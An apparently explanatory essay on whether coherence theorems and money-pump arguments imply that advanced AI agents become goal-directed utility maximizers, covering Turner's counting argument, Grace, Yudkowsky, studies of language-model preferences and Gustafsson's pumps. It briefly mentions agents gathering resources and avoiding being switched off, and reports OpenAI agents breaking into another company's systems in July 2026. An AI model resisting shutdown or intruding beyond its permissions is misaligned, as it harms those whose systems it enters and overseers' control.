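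Suppose an agent first goes left or right. If it goes left, the world ends up in state X whatever it does next. If it goes right, it can choose between Y and Z. Take any coherent set of preferences over lotteries in which X is the best state. If we swap X and Y, the preferences are still coherent, but now Y is best. Swapping X and Z instead makes Z best. Ignoring ties, X is therefore best in one third of the orderings we can get by permuting the three states, and the agent prefers to go right in the other two thirds. If going right let it choose among 99 states instead of two, it would prefer to go right in 99 per cent of the orderings.

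This tendency disappears if the agent's utility depends on its whole sequence of actions. Two of the four possible two-action sequences begin with "left", so the best sequence begins with "left" for half of the orderings and with "right" for the other half. The agent therefore has no general incentive to keep options open. Turner concludes that coherence over final states can provide evidence about what an agent will do, but coherence over action histories provides none.

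These results hold for most orderings, not all. Turner points out in the comments under Shah's post that twitching or doing nothing is still best for some goals. The results also depend on giving equal weight to orderings that differ only by swapping outcomes, whereas the people who build and train an AI favour some goals over others.

Yudkowsky claimed that most possible maximizers would repeat the best thing, but he gave no way of counting them. Turner's method provides one, and it suggests the opposite. Suppose a world has ten regions, each filled with one of two patterns. Only two of the 1,024 possible worlds are uniform, so if every world is reachable and we count all strict orderings equally, about 99.8 per cent of the orderings put a mixed world first. An agent with one of those orderings may well have a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, but it would use the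 resources to build a mixed world.

### Can we use the utility function to predict anything?

Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's construction but thinks it misses why people describe agents as maximizers. We do so when it helps us predict them. A chess player facing a strong program can predict its moves better by asking what would win than by working through its code by hand.

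By contrast, a short computer program could predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. Another program could model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and pick the one that maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the actual twitches and 0 to anything else. Fernandez expects the second program to be longer and no more accurate. He suggests that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it models it as an expected-utility maximizer.

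Shah replied that on a looser version of this idea, where the best model is whichever works best for a particular observer, too many things count as having goals. Some of his relatives understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, but those laptops pose no risk of a takeover. Another reader objected that we would have to work out how a proposed AI behaves to tell whether it met the definition, and we could then check directly whether that behaviour was dangerous.

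Fernandez's test doesn't favour uniformity. Suppose an agent keeps a garden half roses and half tulips. If frost kills the tulips, it replants them, and if a neighbour donates roses, it clears space for more tulips. The hypothesis that it wants an even mixture predicts this behaviour more briefly than a list of its movements would. For a different gardener, the hypothesis that it wants as many roses as possible does the same.

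### Conflicts inside the agent

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) makes two objections to Shah's argument. First, coherence could make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible. Second, for an agent to be coherent, a utility function must fit its actual motives, not just its observed behaviour.

She imagines two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and will probably drive off once they settle the argument.

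Grace gives a similar example about an AI assistant. It buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for what the $5 membership already offered. If its actual motives are to save money and get a good membership, it is wasting a dollar a week and has a reason to change, even though we could also describe it as wanting exactly this series of purchases.

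Grace expects such changes to leave an agent close to where it started. An agent that was willing to trade a red ball for anything from ten to fifteen blue ones might settle on twelve. It is much less likely to start caring about one particular sequence of red and blue balls. She thinks the agent would probably become more goal-directed, since it would also waste less.

She notes that an agent that consistently values red balls at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days faces no such internal pressure. The same is true of an agent with a consistent taste for variety. Suppose an agent uses the additive agent's values for A and B but adds a bonus for mixed worlds, and the bonus varies between 0.3 and 0.6 from one choice to the next. If the agent settled on 0.45, AB would be worth 1.35, still well above AA's 1, so becoming more coherent would not make it prefer a uniform world.

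Nobody knows how strong the pressure to become coherent is. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, an agent would generally reform itself only if it could detect the inconsistency, stood to lose enough for the problem to be worth its attention, saw the loss as a reason to become coherent, and could change its own preferences. Humans have remained inconsistent for hundreds of thousands of years. One commenter objected that we don't know how to identify an agent's inner preferences except through its behaviour, which would bring Shah's problem back.

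### What training would remove

Coherence isn't meant to determine what an agent wants. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* notes that there are at least six consistent ways to rank pizza toppings, and that any of them keeps an agent from paying for a series of trades that leaves it where it started. A half-and-half pizza is another option for the agent to rank.

In 2026, Yudkowsky objected in the comments under Shah's post that Shah had missed the practical argument. If an AI would pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, a cherry for a banana, and an apple for a cherry, Shah can say that it wants a history with circular trades. But Yudkowsky argued that reinforcement learning that grades later results would penalize strategies that trade in circles, so a trained AI is unlikely to end up with such a preference. He added that AIs with such preferences would have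 been too incoherent to carry out the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems.

Another commenter replied that this argument has two parts. The first is that the agent will care about later results, and the second is that a very capable agent that cares about them will act like a consistent maximizer. Training may well make the first part true, and the commenter strongly expected it to hold by default for powerful AIs. But it is a premise about how people build AI and doesn't follow from coherence.

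To show that the premise matters, the commenter imagined a class of teenagers playing a stock-market game. They don't care about ending up with more play money, only about making the share prices show funny numbers, so they pass up easy profits. A third participant answered that these players would soon run out of money and traders with consistent strategies would then dominate the market. This answer is also a claim about how a particular environment selects among agents.

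Shah has moved somewhat toward Yudkowsky's view. He wrote in the same comments that he had come to think deep reinforcement learning was more likely to lead to very capable AI than he once thought, and so expected such systems to be more goal-directed. He still denies that the theorem alone gives any reason to expect goal-directedness.

Whether training encourages a taste for variety depends on how the trainers grade worlds. If they use the additive agent's utilities, AA scores 1 and AB scores 0.9, so training discourages the mixture. If they use the variety-valuing agent's utilities, AB scores 1.5 and training encourages it. Both sets of grades apply to finished worlds, and neither rewards running in circles. If A and B always earn the same grade, AA and AB score equally, and training favors neither taste.

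### Do language models have utility functions?

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether the choices of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, fit a utility function. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, using pairs from a list of 500 events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers varied the order of the options and repeated the questions to estimate how often each model chose each event.

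They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, in which each event's utility varies randomly around an average, and the probability of choosing one event over another is the chance that its utility comes out higher. The fit was better for larger language models, and in the largest ones the chance that three sampled preferences formed a cycle fell below 1 per cent. Larger models' utilities for lotteries were also closer to the expected utilities of the prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

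Some later results agree. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models in four domains (religion, animals, countries and policy). The utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and never less than 88.9 per cent, but the study also found a gap between these utilities and how the models behaved. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1. Its models did worst on the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires that adding another option not change the preference between two existing ones. This is a different condition from the independence axiom.

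Other tests found more inconsistency. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested for a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If a model chooses X over Y 84 per cent of the time and Y over Z 60 per cent of the time, it should choose X over Z at least 84 per cent of the time. Every model violated this condition on every dataset. The study concludes that no single ordering with the same kind of random noise on each option could explain the results.

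That conclusion doesn't fully refute Mazeika and colleagues, because their model lets some utilities vary more than others. Suppose X, Y and Z have average utilities of 1, 0 and −1, with variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 15.5. The Thurstonian formula then gives 84 per cent for X over Y and 60 per cent for Y over Z, but only 69 per cent for X over Z. Choices based on a single ordering can therefore violate the stricter condition if Z's utility has a much larger variance.

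*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested each of five models on 12 sets of moral dilemmas that differed in severity and order of presentation. A single ranking of moral principles fitted 36 of the 60 sets of choices, and no model's choices were transitive in all 12. The study found little evidence that the models were switching between several consistent rankings, the kind of explanation that *Multiple latent orderings* favours.

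Asking for amounts tests coherence more strictly than asking for choices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to estimate how much a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. If the person would pay $300 for one flight and $220 for another, they should be willing to pay $80 to swap the second for the first. The models' answers departed so far from this pattern that no single utility function could summarize them faithfully.

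### Has anyone tested for variety?

None of these measurements shows whether a language model values variety for its own sake. The additive agent and the variety-valuing agent would both get perfect scores for transitivity, and assigning a separate utility to each of the four worlds would fit either agent's preferences exactly. Ford and colleagues allow the value of a flight to depend on its features in any way, so the inconsistencies they found aren't failures of separability.

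*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes a way to test whether language models satisfy the independence axiom, but a model that valued variety within outcomes could also pass.

Mazeika and colleagues come closest. They asked models to compare different numbers of a single good, such as lives saved in one country, and found that utility often rose with the logarithm of the number, so each further unit added less. But we can't infer from this how a model would value two goods together. Suppose the utility of *n* units of either X or Y alone is ln *n*, so ten units of one good are worth 2.30. If a model calculates the utility of each good separately and adds the two, five units of each are worth 2 × ln 5 = 3.22, and it prefers the mixture. If it takes the logarithm of the total number, five of each are worth 2.30, and it is indifferent.

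Diminishing returns may also depend on how researchers ask. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models rated how the results of gambles would feel. Their ratings rose less and less steeply with the size of the result when they rated each result alone, but the relationship was closer to a straight line when they could see other results or their earlier ratings.

Researchers could test this directly by asking a model to choose between A and B for one region, first when the other region holds A and then when it holds B. If the model chooses the option that makes the regions differ both times, it has the same preference as the variety-valuing agent. The researchers would have to rule out that the model prefers variety only as a means to something else, for example by stating that both worlds are equally useful and that nobody in them will get bored. They would also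 have to repeat the question in different words, since some models change their answers when only the presentation changes.

### Fitting the past and predicting the future

Suppose we watch an agent make AB, and we then assign AB a utility of 1 and every other world 0. This function fits what we saw, but so would countless others that rank AB first, and we have no reason to trust this one's predictions about other choices. If AB becomes impossible, this function implies that the agent will be indifferent between AA, BA and BB. If the agent then chooses AA, we can just raise the utility of AA and claim the function fits again.

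If we instead state the variety-valuing agent's utilities before it acts, we can be wrong. We predict that the agent will make BA if it can't make AB, and AA if it can make only a uniform world. If it can have AA for certain, it should also refuse a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of AB and an 80 per cent chance of BB, because the gamble's expected utility is only 0.94. If it accepted, the utilities we stated would be wrong. We could explain its choice by counting the thrill of gambling as part of the outcomes, but we would then be describing an agent with different tastes, and we would have to predict its next choice.

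## Do money pumps push towards uniformity or away from it?

The usual argument that capable agents will be coherent relies on money pumps. A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something it ranks below what it could have kept. An agent that pays to switch from A to B and then pays to switch back can look like a victim of one, so money pumps might seem to favour agents that find one good thing and stay with it.

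### The dean and the three contracts

The first published money-pump example dates from 1955. As Gustafsson (2022) retells it in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a candidate has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The dean could instead offer an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because the higher rank outweighs the extra $500. But the candidate prefers assistant to full, because an extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. These preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity.

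The dean charges $20 for each change of contract.

1. The candidate pays to swap the full professorship for the assistant one.
2. The candidate pays to swap the assistant professorship for the associate one.
3. The candidate pays to swap the associate professorship for the full one.

The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

A candidate who knew about all three offers could avoid this by reasoning backwards. Taking the second offer would lead to taking the third, which would return them to the full professorship with less money. They prefer the assistant post to that, so they would stop after the first swap.

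But foresight isn't always enough to avoid a money pump. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) presents a pump in which accepting any offer ends the dealings. The candidate starts with the full professorship, and the dean first offers to go away in return for a small payment. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers the associate post for free, and after a second refusal, the assistant post, also for free.

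At the third offer, the candidate would take the assistant post. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to the assistant post, so the candidate would accept the second offer and take the associate post. Refusing the first offer would then lead to the associate post, and the candidate prefers the full professorship minus a small payment. So the candidate accepts the first offer and pays, although refusing all three offers would have left them with the same professorship without paying.

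The variety-valuing agent's preferences don't go in a circle. It ranks AB and BA first, then AA, then BB. It pays for a swap only if the new world has a higher utility even after the payment, so a series of such swaps can't bring it back to where it started with less money.

### Paying to change and change back

The case looks different when the agent swaps over several days. Suppose it gets 0.5 utility for a day of A and 0.4 for a day of B, plus 0.6 whenever the pattern differs from the previous day's. It has A on the first day, pays a cent for B on the second, and pays another cent to return to A on the third. It ends with A and two cents less, just as the candidate ended with the original contract and $60 less.

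But the agent bought a day of B. If losing a cent lowers its utility by 0.01, the history ABA is worth 2.6 − 0.02 = 2.58, while keeping A for all three days would have been worth 1.5. The dean's candidate, by contrast, got nothing they wanted from holding the other contracts for a few minutes.

To tell whether someone has exploited the agent, we have to compare the history it got with the others it could have had. If a neighbour would have made both swaps for free, the agent could have had ABA, worth 2.6, without paying, so the two cents were a loss. But an agent that knew about the neighbour and maximized utility over histories wouldn't have paid. It would also refuse to pay for two swaps within the same minute, because they would leave it with three days of A, worth 1.48 after the payments.

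Grace, writing for AI Impacts, gives an everyday version of this case. A traveller pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. They do this because they want to spend some time in Paris, though the airline could claim to have pumped money out of them, since they end up where they started.

It can be hard to tell from an agent's trades what it prefers. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Its preferences might be circular, or it might want a banana first, then a carrot, then an apple. We could find out by offering all three swaps at once, with no time to enjoy the food in between. An agent that wanted the sequence would refuse, while one with circular preferences might pay again.

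If agents can care about histories, the dean's candidate might also claim to care about how they got the contract. They could prefer the associate post to "the full post, paid for when I could have kept it for free". Gustafsson replies with a rule much like Broome's for when two outcomes count as different. He argues that it is irrational to care about having lost a free option for its own sake, because the lost option is a sunk cost.

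This reply doesn't apply to the agent that wants a change from A. Its preference depends on what it had yesterday, whereas the candidate's excuse depends on what they could have had.

### The pump for independence

Under the independence axiom, a coherent agent can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. Gustafsson has a money pump that works against agents that violate the axiom, including those that prefer the toss because it spreads the chances over different results.

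Suppose an agent values AA at 1 and BB at 0.8, and adds 0.2 to the expected utility of any lottery whose result is uncertain. It values a fair toss between the two worlds at 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, so it prefers the toss to AA for certain. It starts with a ticket that gives BB on heads and AA on tails. Before the toss, an exploiter offers to leave if the agent pays a cent. If the agent refuses and the coin lands heads, the exploiter will offer to swap BB for AA. The agent can choose among three plans.

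| Plan | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the cent | BB, less a cent | AA, less a cent | 1.09 |
| Refuse, and keep BB after heads | BB | AA | 1.10 |
| Refuse, and swap BB for AA after heads | AA | AA | 1.00 |

The agent likes the second plan best but can predict that it won't follow through. Once the coin has landed heads, no uncertainty remains and the agent will prefer AA to BB. Refusing therefore leads to the third plan, so the agent pays the cent. However the coin lands, it has a cent less than if it had refused both offers.

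The variety-valuing agent doesn't pay. It values the ticket at 0.9 and AA at 1, so it refuses the first offer and, after heads, accepts the second. Because it assigns each outcome a fixed utility, it never wants to abandon its best plan halfway through, so this kind of pump can't work on it.

Money-pump arguments also count against some preferences for sameness. The economist Maurice Allais described two choices in 1953. The first is between $1 million for certain and a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. Many people choose the certain million in the first case, giving up a chance of $5 million to get the same prize whatever happens, but choose the 10 per cent chance of $5 million in the second. This pair of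 choices violates independence.

For these people, Gustafsson starts with a coin toss between the two options they reject. Whichever way the coin lands, they will pay, say, $2 to swap the option they get for the one they prefer. But a toss between the two rejected options gives the same overall chances as a toss between the two preferred ones: 5 per cent for $5 million, 50 per cent for $1 million and 45 per cent for nothing. Swapping would therefore cost them $2 without changing their overall chances. Foreseeing this, they pay $1 at the start to prevent the swap, although they could have refused every offer and paid nothing.

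### What the pump assumes

Gustafsson's argument for independence needs several premises about choices over time.

- *Small payments*: an agent that prefers one thing to another still prefers it after some small payment.
- *Foresight*: the agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account, at least where it could get to those choices without having acted irrationally.
- *Decision-tree separability*: whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point.
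- *Unexploitability*: a rational agent that knows the whole set-up doesn't pay for what it could have kept by refusing every offer.
- *Invulnerability*: if certain preferences force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

These premises rule out preferences that reverse when the agent mixes each option with the same third option. The axiom also forbids an agent that prefers AA to BB from being indifferent between the two mixtures. To cover this case, Gustafsson takes a little money away from AA. The agent still prefers the slightly worse AA to BB, but it now prefers the mixture containing BB to the one containing the worsened AA, so its preference reverses. This step also relies on completeness, transitivity and the principle that making one possible prize worse makes a lottery worse.

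Separability is the most disputed premise. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* points out that an agent that foresees a pump could refuse the trades, though this sometimes means choosing an option it likes less at that moment. The agent with the ticket could decide to keep BB after heads and stick to that.

Gustafsson asks how the agent would stick to its plan. If it still prefers AA when the coin lands heads, it has to act against its own preference, and its reason for making the plan no longer applies. If it changes its preferences to suit the plan, it gives up the preferences that the argument was meant to show were irrational. And if it can bind itself in advance, it has an option that the original set-up didn't include, and an exploiter could charge for that option.

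Separability lets an agent remember its past, despite the post's title. The agent that values variety chooses differently after a day of A than after a day of B because different histories are still possible, and separability allows choices to differ for that reason.

### Adding up without a limit

Another exploitation argument applies to agents that add up the value of regions. Suppose every region filled with A adds 1 to the agent's utility, and the number of regions has no limit. A ticket gives the agent two such regions with probability 1/2, four with probability 1/4, eight with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible win adds 1 to the ticket's expected utility, which is therefore infinite.

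Whatever the agent wins will be finite, and so worth less to it than a fresh ticket. Whether it wins eight regions or a million, it will swap them for a fresh ticket, even if it must give up two more regions to do so.

An exploiter can use this in the same way as the coin toss. Before the first ticket pays out, the exploiter offers to go away for one region. The agent knows that if it refuses, it will later swap its winnings for a fresh ticket minus two regions. Keeping the first ticket minus one region is better, since each possible prize is one region larger and just as likely. So the agent gives up a region, although it could have kept the whole ticket.

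This agent satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for all lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, which are the only ones Gustafsson's main argument covers. He notes that extending expected utility to infinitely many outcomes requires a further condition, that replacing every entry in a lottery with something at least as good must produce a lottery at least as good as the original. The additive agent violates this condition. It prefers a fresh ticket minus two regions to any particular win, but replacing every win this way turns the original ticket into a ticket minus two regions, which is worse.

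Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a similar trap with two tickets. Each has an infinite expected value, and their prizes are linked. Whatever the first turns out to be worth, the second is worth more on average, and vice versa. A buyer who reasons this way pays a cent to swap the first for the second and another cent to swap back. But the tickets offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so an agent that looked only at those would be indifferent and wouldn't pay.

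### McGee's bets

Vann McGee gave the best-known argument of this kind in *An airtight Dutch book* (1999). A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. In Arntzenius and colleagues' version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and offers an endless list of bets. The table shows the first four, for an agent that values each dollar equally.

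| First tails | Chance | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 1/2 | +3 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss 2 | 1/4 | 0 | +9 | −10 | 0 |
| Toss 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | +21 | −22 |
| Never | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

Every bet has a positive expected value, so the agent takes them all. No matter which toss is the first to land tails, the agent loses a dollar more on one bet than it gains on the bet before. If tails never comes, the agent loses a dollar on the first bet. The agent therefore loses a dollar in every case, even though the expected values of the separate bets add up to $2.

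The trick depends on stakes that roughly double from one bet to the next. The blog post *Trust in Bayes* explains that the trick works on any agent whose utility is unbounded in some quantity, such as the number of human lives. A comment on the post adds that bounding utilities prevents the mismatch between the package and its parts.

Bounded utility doesn't protect an agent from every endless series of trades, though. In another puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, a bank hands out ten numbered roubles at noon, ten more at 12:30, ten more at 12:45, and so on, with infinitely many payments before one o'clock. Each time, the customer must burn the lowest-numbered rouble they have. The pile grows by nine roubles at every step, but by one o'clock the customer has burned every rouble. A customer whose utility from *r* roubles is *r*/(*r* + 1), which never reaches 1, would still find each step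 attractive.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Dutch books have no force in infinite cases, and that a reasonable agent's utility may be unbounded. Gustafsson also denies that endless trades show ordinary preferences to be irrational. If accepting every offer leads to a loss, an agent with foresight can't be rationally required to accept them all, because it would then foresee the loss and refuse the first offer. His reply doesn't help the agent with the ticket, which faces only two offers and loses because it uses foresight. Someone could still defend that agent by denying that rationality includes the extra requirement for infinite lotteries.

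### Ways to keep utility bounded

In an online debate about whether tiny harms to enough people could add up to something terrible, Neel Krishnaswami argued that total utility can't be a sum over people, because utility must be bounded to avoid Dutch books and such a sum exceeds any bound if there are enough people. If correct, his argument would challenge one of the assumptions behind many arguments for uniform worlds, but an agent can avoid Dutch books in several ways and still want a uniform world.

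The simplest is a limit on the number of regions. If the world can hold at most 1,024 regions and the ticket's larger prizes shrink to fit, the ticket is worth 11 regions. The agent will still swap a win of eight regions for a fresh ticket, but it will keep a win of sixteen. It can still add up the value of its regions, and if A is the best pattern in each, it will fill them all with A. But it has to be certain of the limit, because if it thinks there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that the ticket has no limit, the ticket's expected utility is infinite again.

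An agent can also give regions unequal weights. Suppose the first region counts for 1/2, the second for 1/4, the third for 1/8, and so on, so the weights add up to 1. If the ticket fills regions with A in that order, two good regions are worth 0.75, four are worth 0.94, and the ticket is worth 0.86, so the agent keeps any win of four or more. Its utility is still additive, and A everywhere is still best. But the thirtieth region has less than a billionth of the total weight, which is hard to justify if the regions are equally good places or lives. Discounting the future has the same effect on distant days.

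A third way is to treat all regions equally and apply a bounded, increasing function to the total. If *n* good regions have a utility of *n*/(*n* + 1), two are worth 0.67, four are worth 0.80, and the ticket is worth 0.76. The agent again keeps any win of four or more. It becomes very cautious when it already has a lot. With a thousand good regions, it would refuse a gamble with a 99.8 per cent chance of any larger number and a 0.2 per cent chance of none.

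This agent's utility is no longer a sum over regions, so Krishnaswami's conclusion holds. But its ranking of worlds hasn't changed, because a higher total always means a higher utility. In the two-region world, where A adds 0.5 and B adds 0.4, the function gives AA 0.50, AB 0.47 and BB 0.44.

The problem also affects some agents that value variety. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of different patterns in the world, and there are infinitely many possible patterns. A ticket with a 1/2 chance of two new patterns, a 1/4 chance of four, and so on has infinite expected utility for this agent too. The agent can avoid the problem with a bounded utility function that increases with the number of patterns, so it still prefers more patterns to fewer.

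Whether an agent wants variety can depend on where it bounds value. If it limits the value of each type of experience separately, as on MacAskill's Saturation View, it has a reason to move on to other types, which it lacks if it limits only the total. The threat of exploitation gives it no reason to choose one kind of bound over the other.

### Can an agent avoid exploitation without the axioms?

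All of this assumes that an agent must satisfy the axioms to avoid exploitation. Bales argues that nobody has shown this for the continuity axiom. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but won't accept any risk of Z, however small, to get X instead of Y. It will pay a penny to remove a 1 per cent chance of Z from an otherwise certain X, and the same to remove a one-in-a-billion chance. Although these payments may seem strange, they don't guarantee a loss, because the agent might otherwise have ended up with Z.

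Gustafsson agrees that this is not quite a money pump, but still finds it a compelling reason to accept continuity. Bales is less convinced. He imagines an AI that gives infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people, and would pay a fixed cost to avoid any chance of it. That wouldn't make the AI easy to exploit, because if someone demanded £100 to prevent infinite suffering, the AI would have to consider whether they were lying and whether it could prevent more by spending the £100 differently.

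The philosopher Elliott Thornley has a similar doubt about completeness. An agent might be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album, even if someone adds a dollar to the egg. This isn't indifference, because an indifferent agent would choose the egg and the dollar. Someone could try to exploit this by getting the agent to swap the egg and a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, but together they leave it with a dollar less than it started with.

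Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. After trading the egg and the dollar for the album, the agent refuses to trade the album for the egg alone. If it knows in advance which trades are coming, it can follow this policy without acting against a preference. It would be safe from pumps that exploit such gaps, although no single utility function could represent its preferences.

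Gustafsson considers a similar rule and objects that it gives the agent no reason to refuse the second swap. By then the egg with the dollar is no longer available, and the agent doesn't prefer the album to the egg alone, so refusing may be permissible but isn't rationally required. Thornley can accept this, because his claim is about what advanced AI systems might do, and a system could follow the policy without being rationally required to. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if we only want a model of how an AI behaves. Each time an agent with Thornley's policy turns something down, it limits its later choices, so over time it may behave more like an agent with complete preferences.

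### Is it worth being unexploitable?

Even if only expected-utility maximizers are completely safe from exploitation, a capable agent may not need complete safety. Bales points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Firms face strong competition yet still use majority voting, presumably because few people can exploit the circular preferences or because voting has other advantages.

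Someone can exploit an agent's preferences only if they know what those preferences are and can offer the right trades. Even an agent that satisfied every axiom could lose money to fraud, threats or a better-informed investor. Bales adds that developers who work on perfect consistency have less time to improve the system in other ways, and that calculating expected utilities over detailed descriptions of the world quickly becomes unmanageable.

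An AI might also have a reason not to make its successor more consistent than itself. Suppose it prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and could build a successor that prefers X to Z. That successor would pay to swap Z for X, even though the first AI prefers Z.

Gustafsson would still consider circular preferences irrational. He argues that exploitation is a sign of irrationality because the agent pays for something it could have kept, whatever the amount. And if adding a penny to every option leaves an agent's circular preferences unchanged, a longer version of the pump can make it pay more than a million dollars up front. But an agent can remain irrational in this sense for a long time if nobody offers it the trades.

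Bales therefore predicts only that the pressure to avoid exploitation will bring AI systems closer to expected-utility maximization than they would otherwise be, especially in situations they often face and where exploitation is a serious risk. An AI that often traded with people might learn not to pay for three swaps that left it where it started, but avoiding exploitation would give it no reason to stop paying for a day of B between two days of A.
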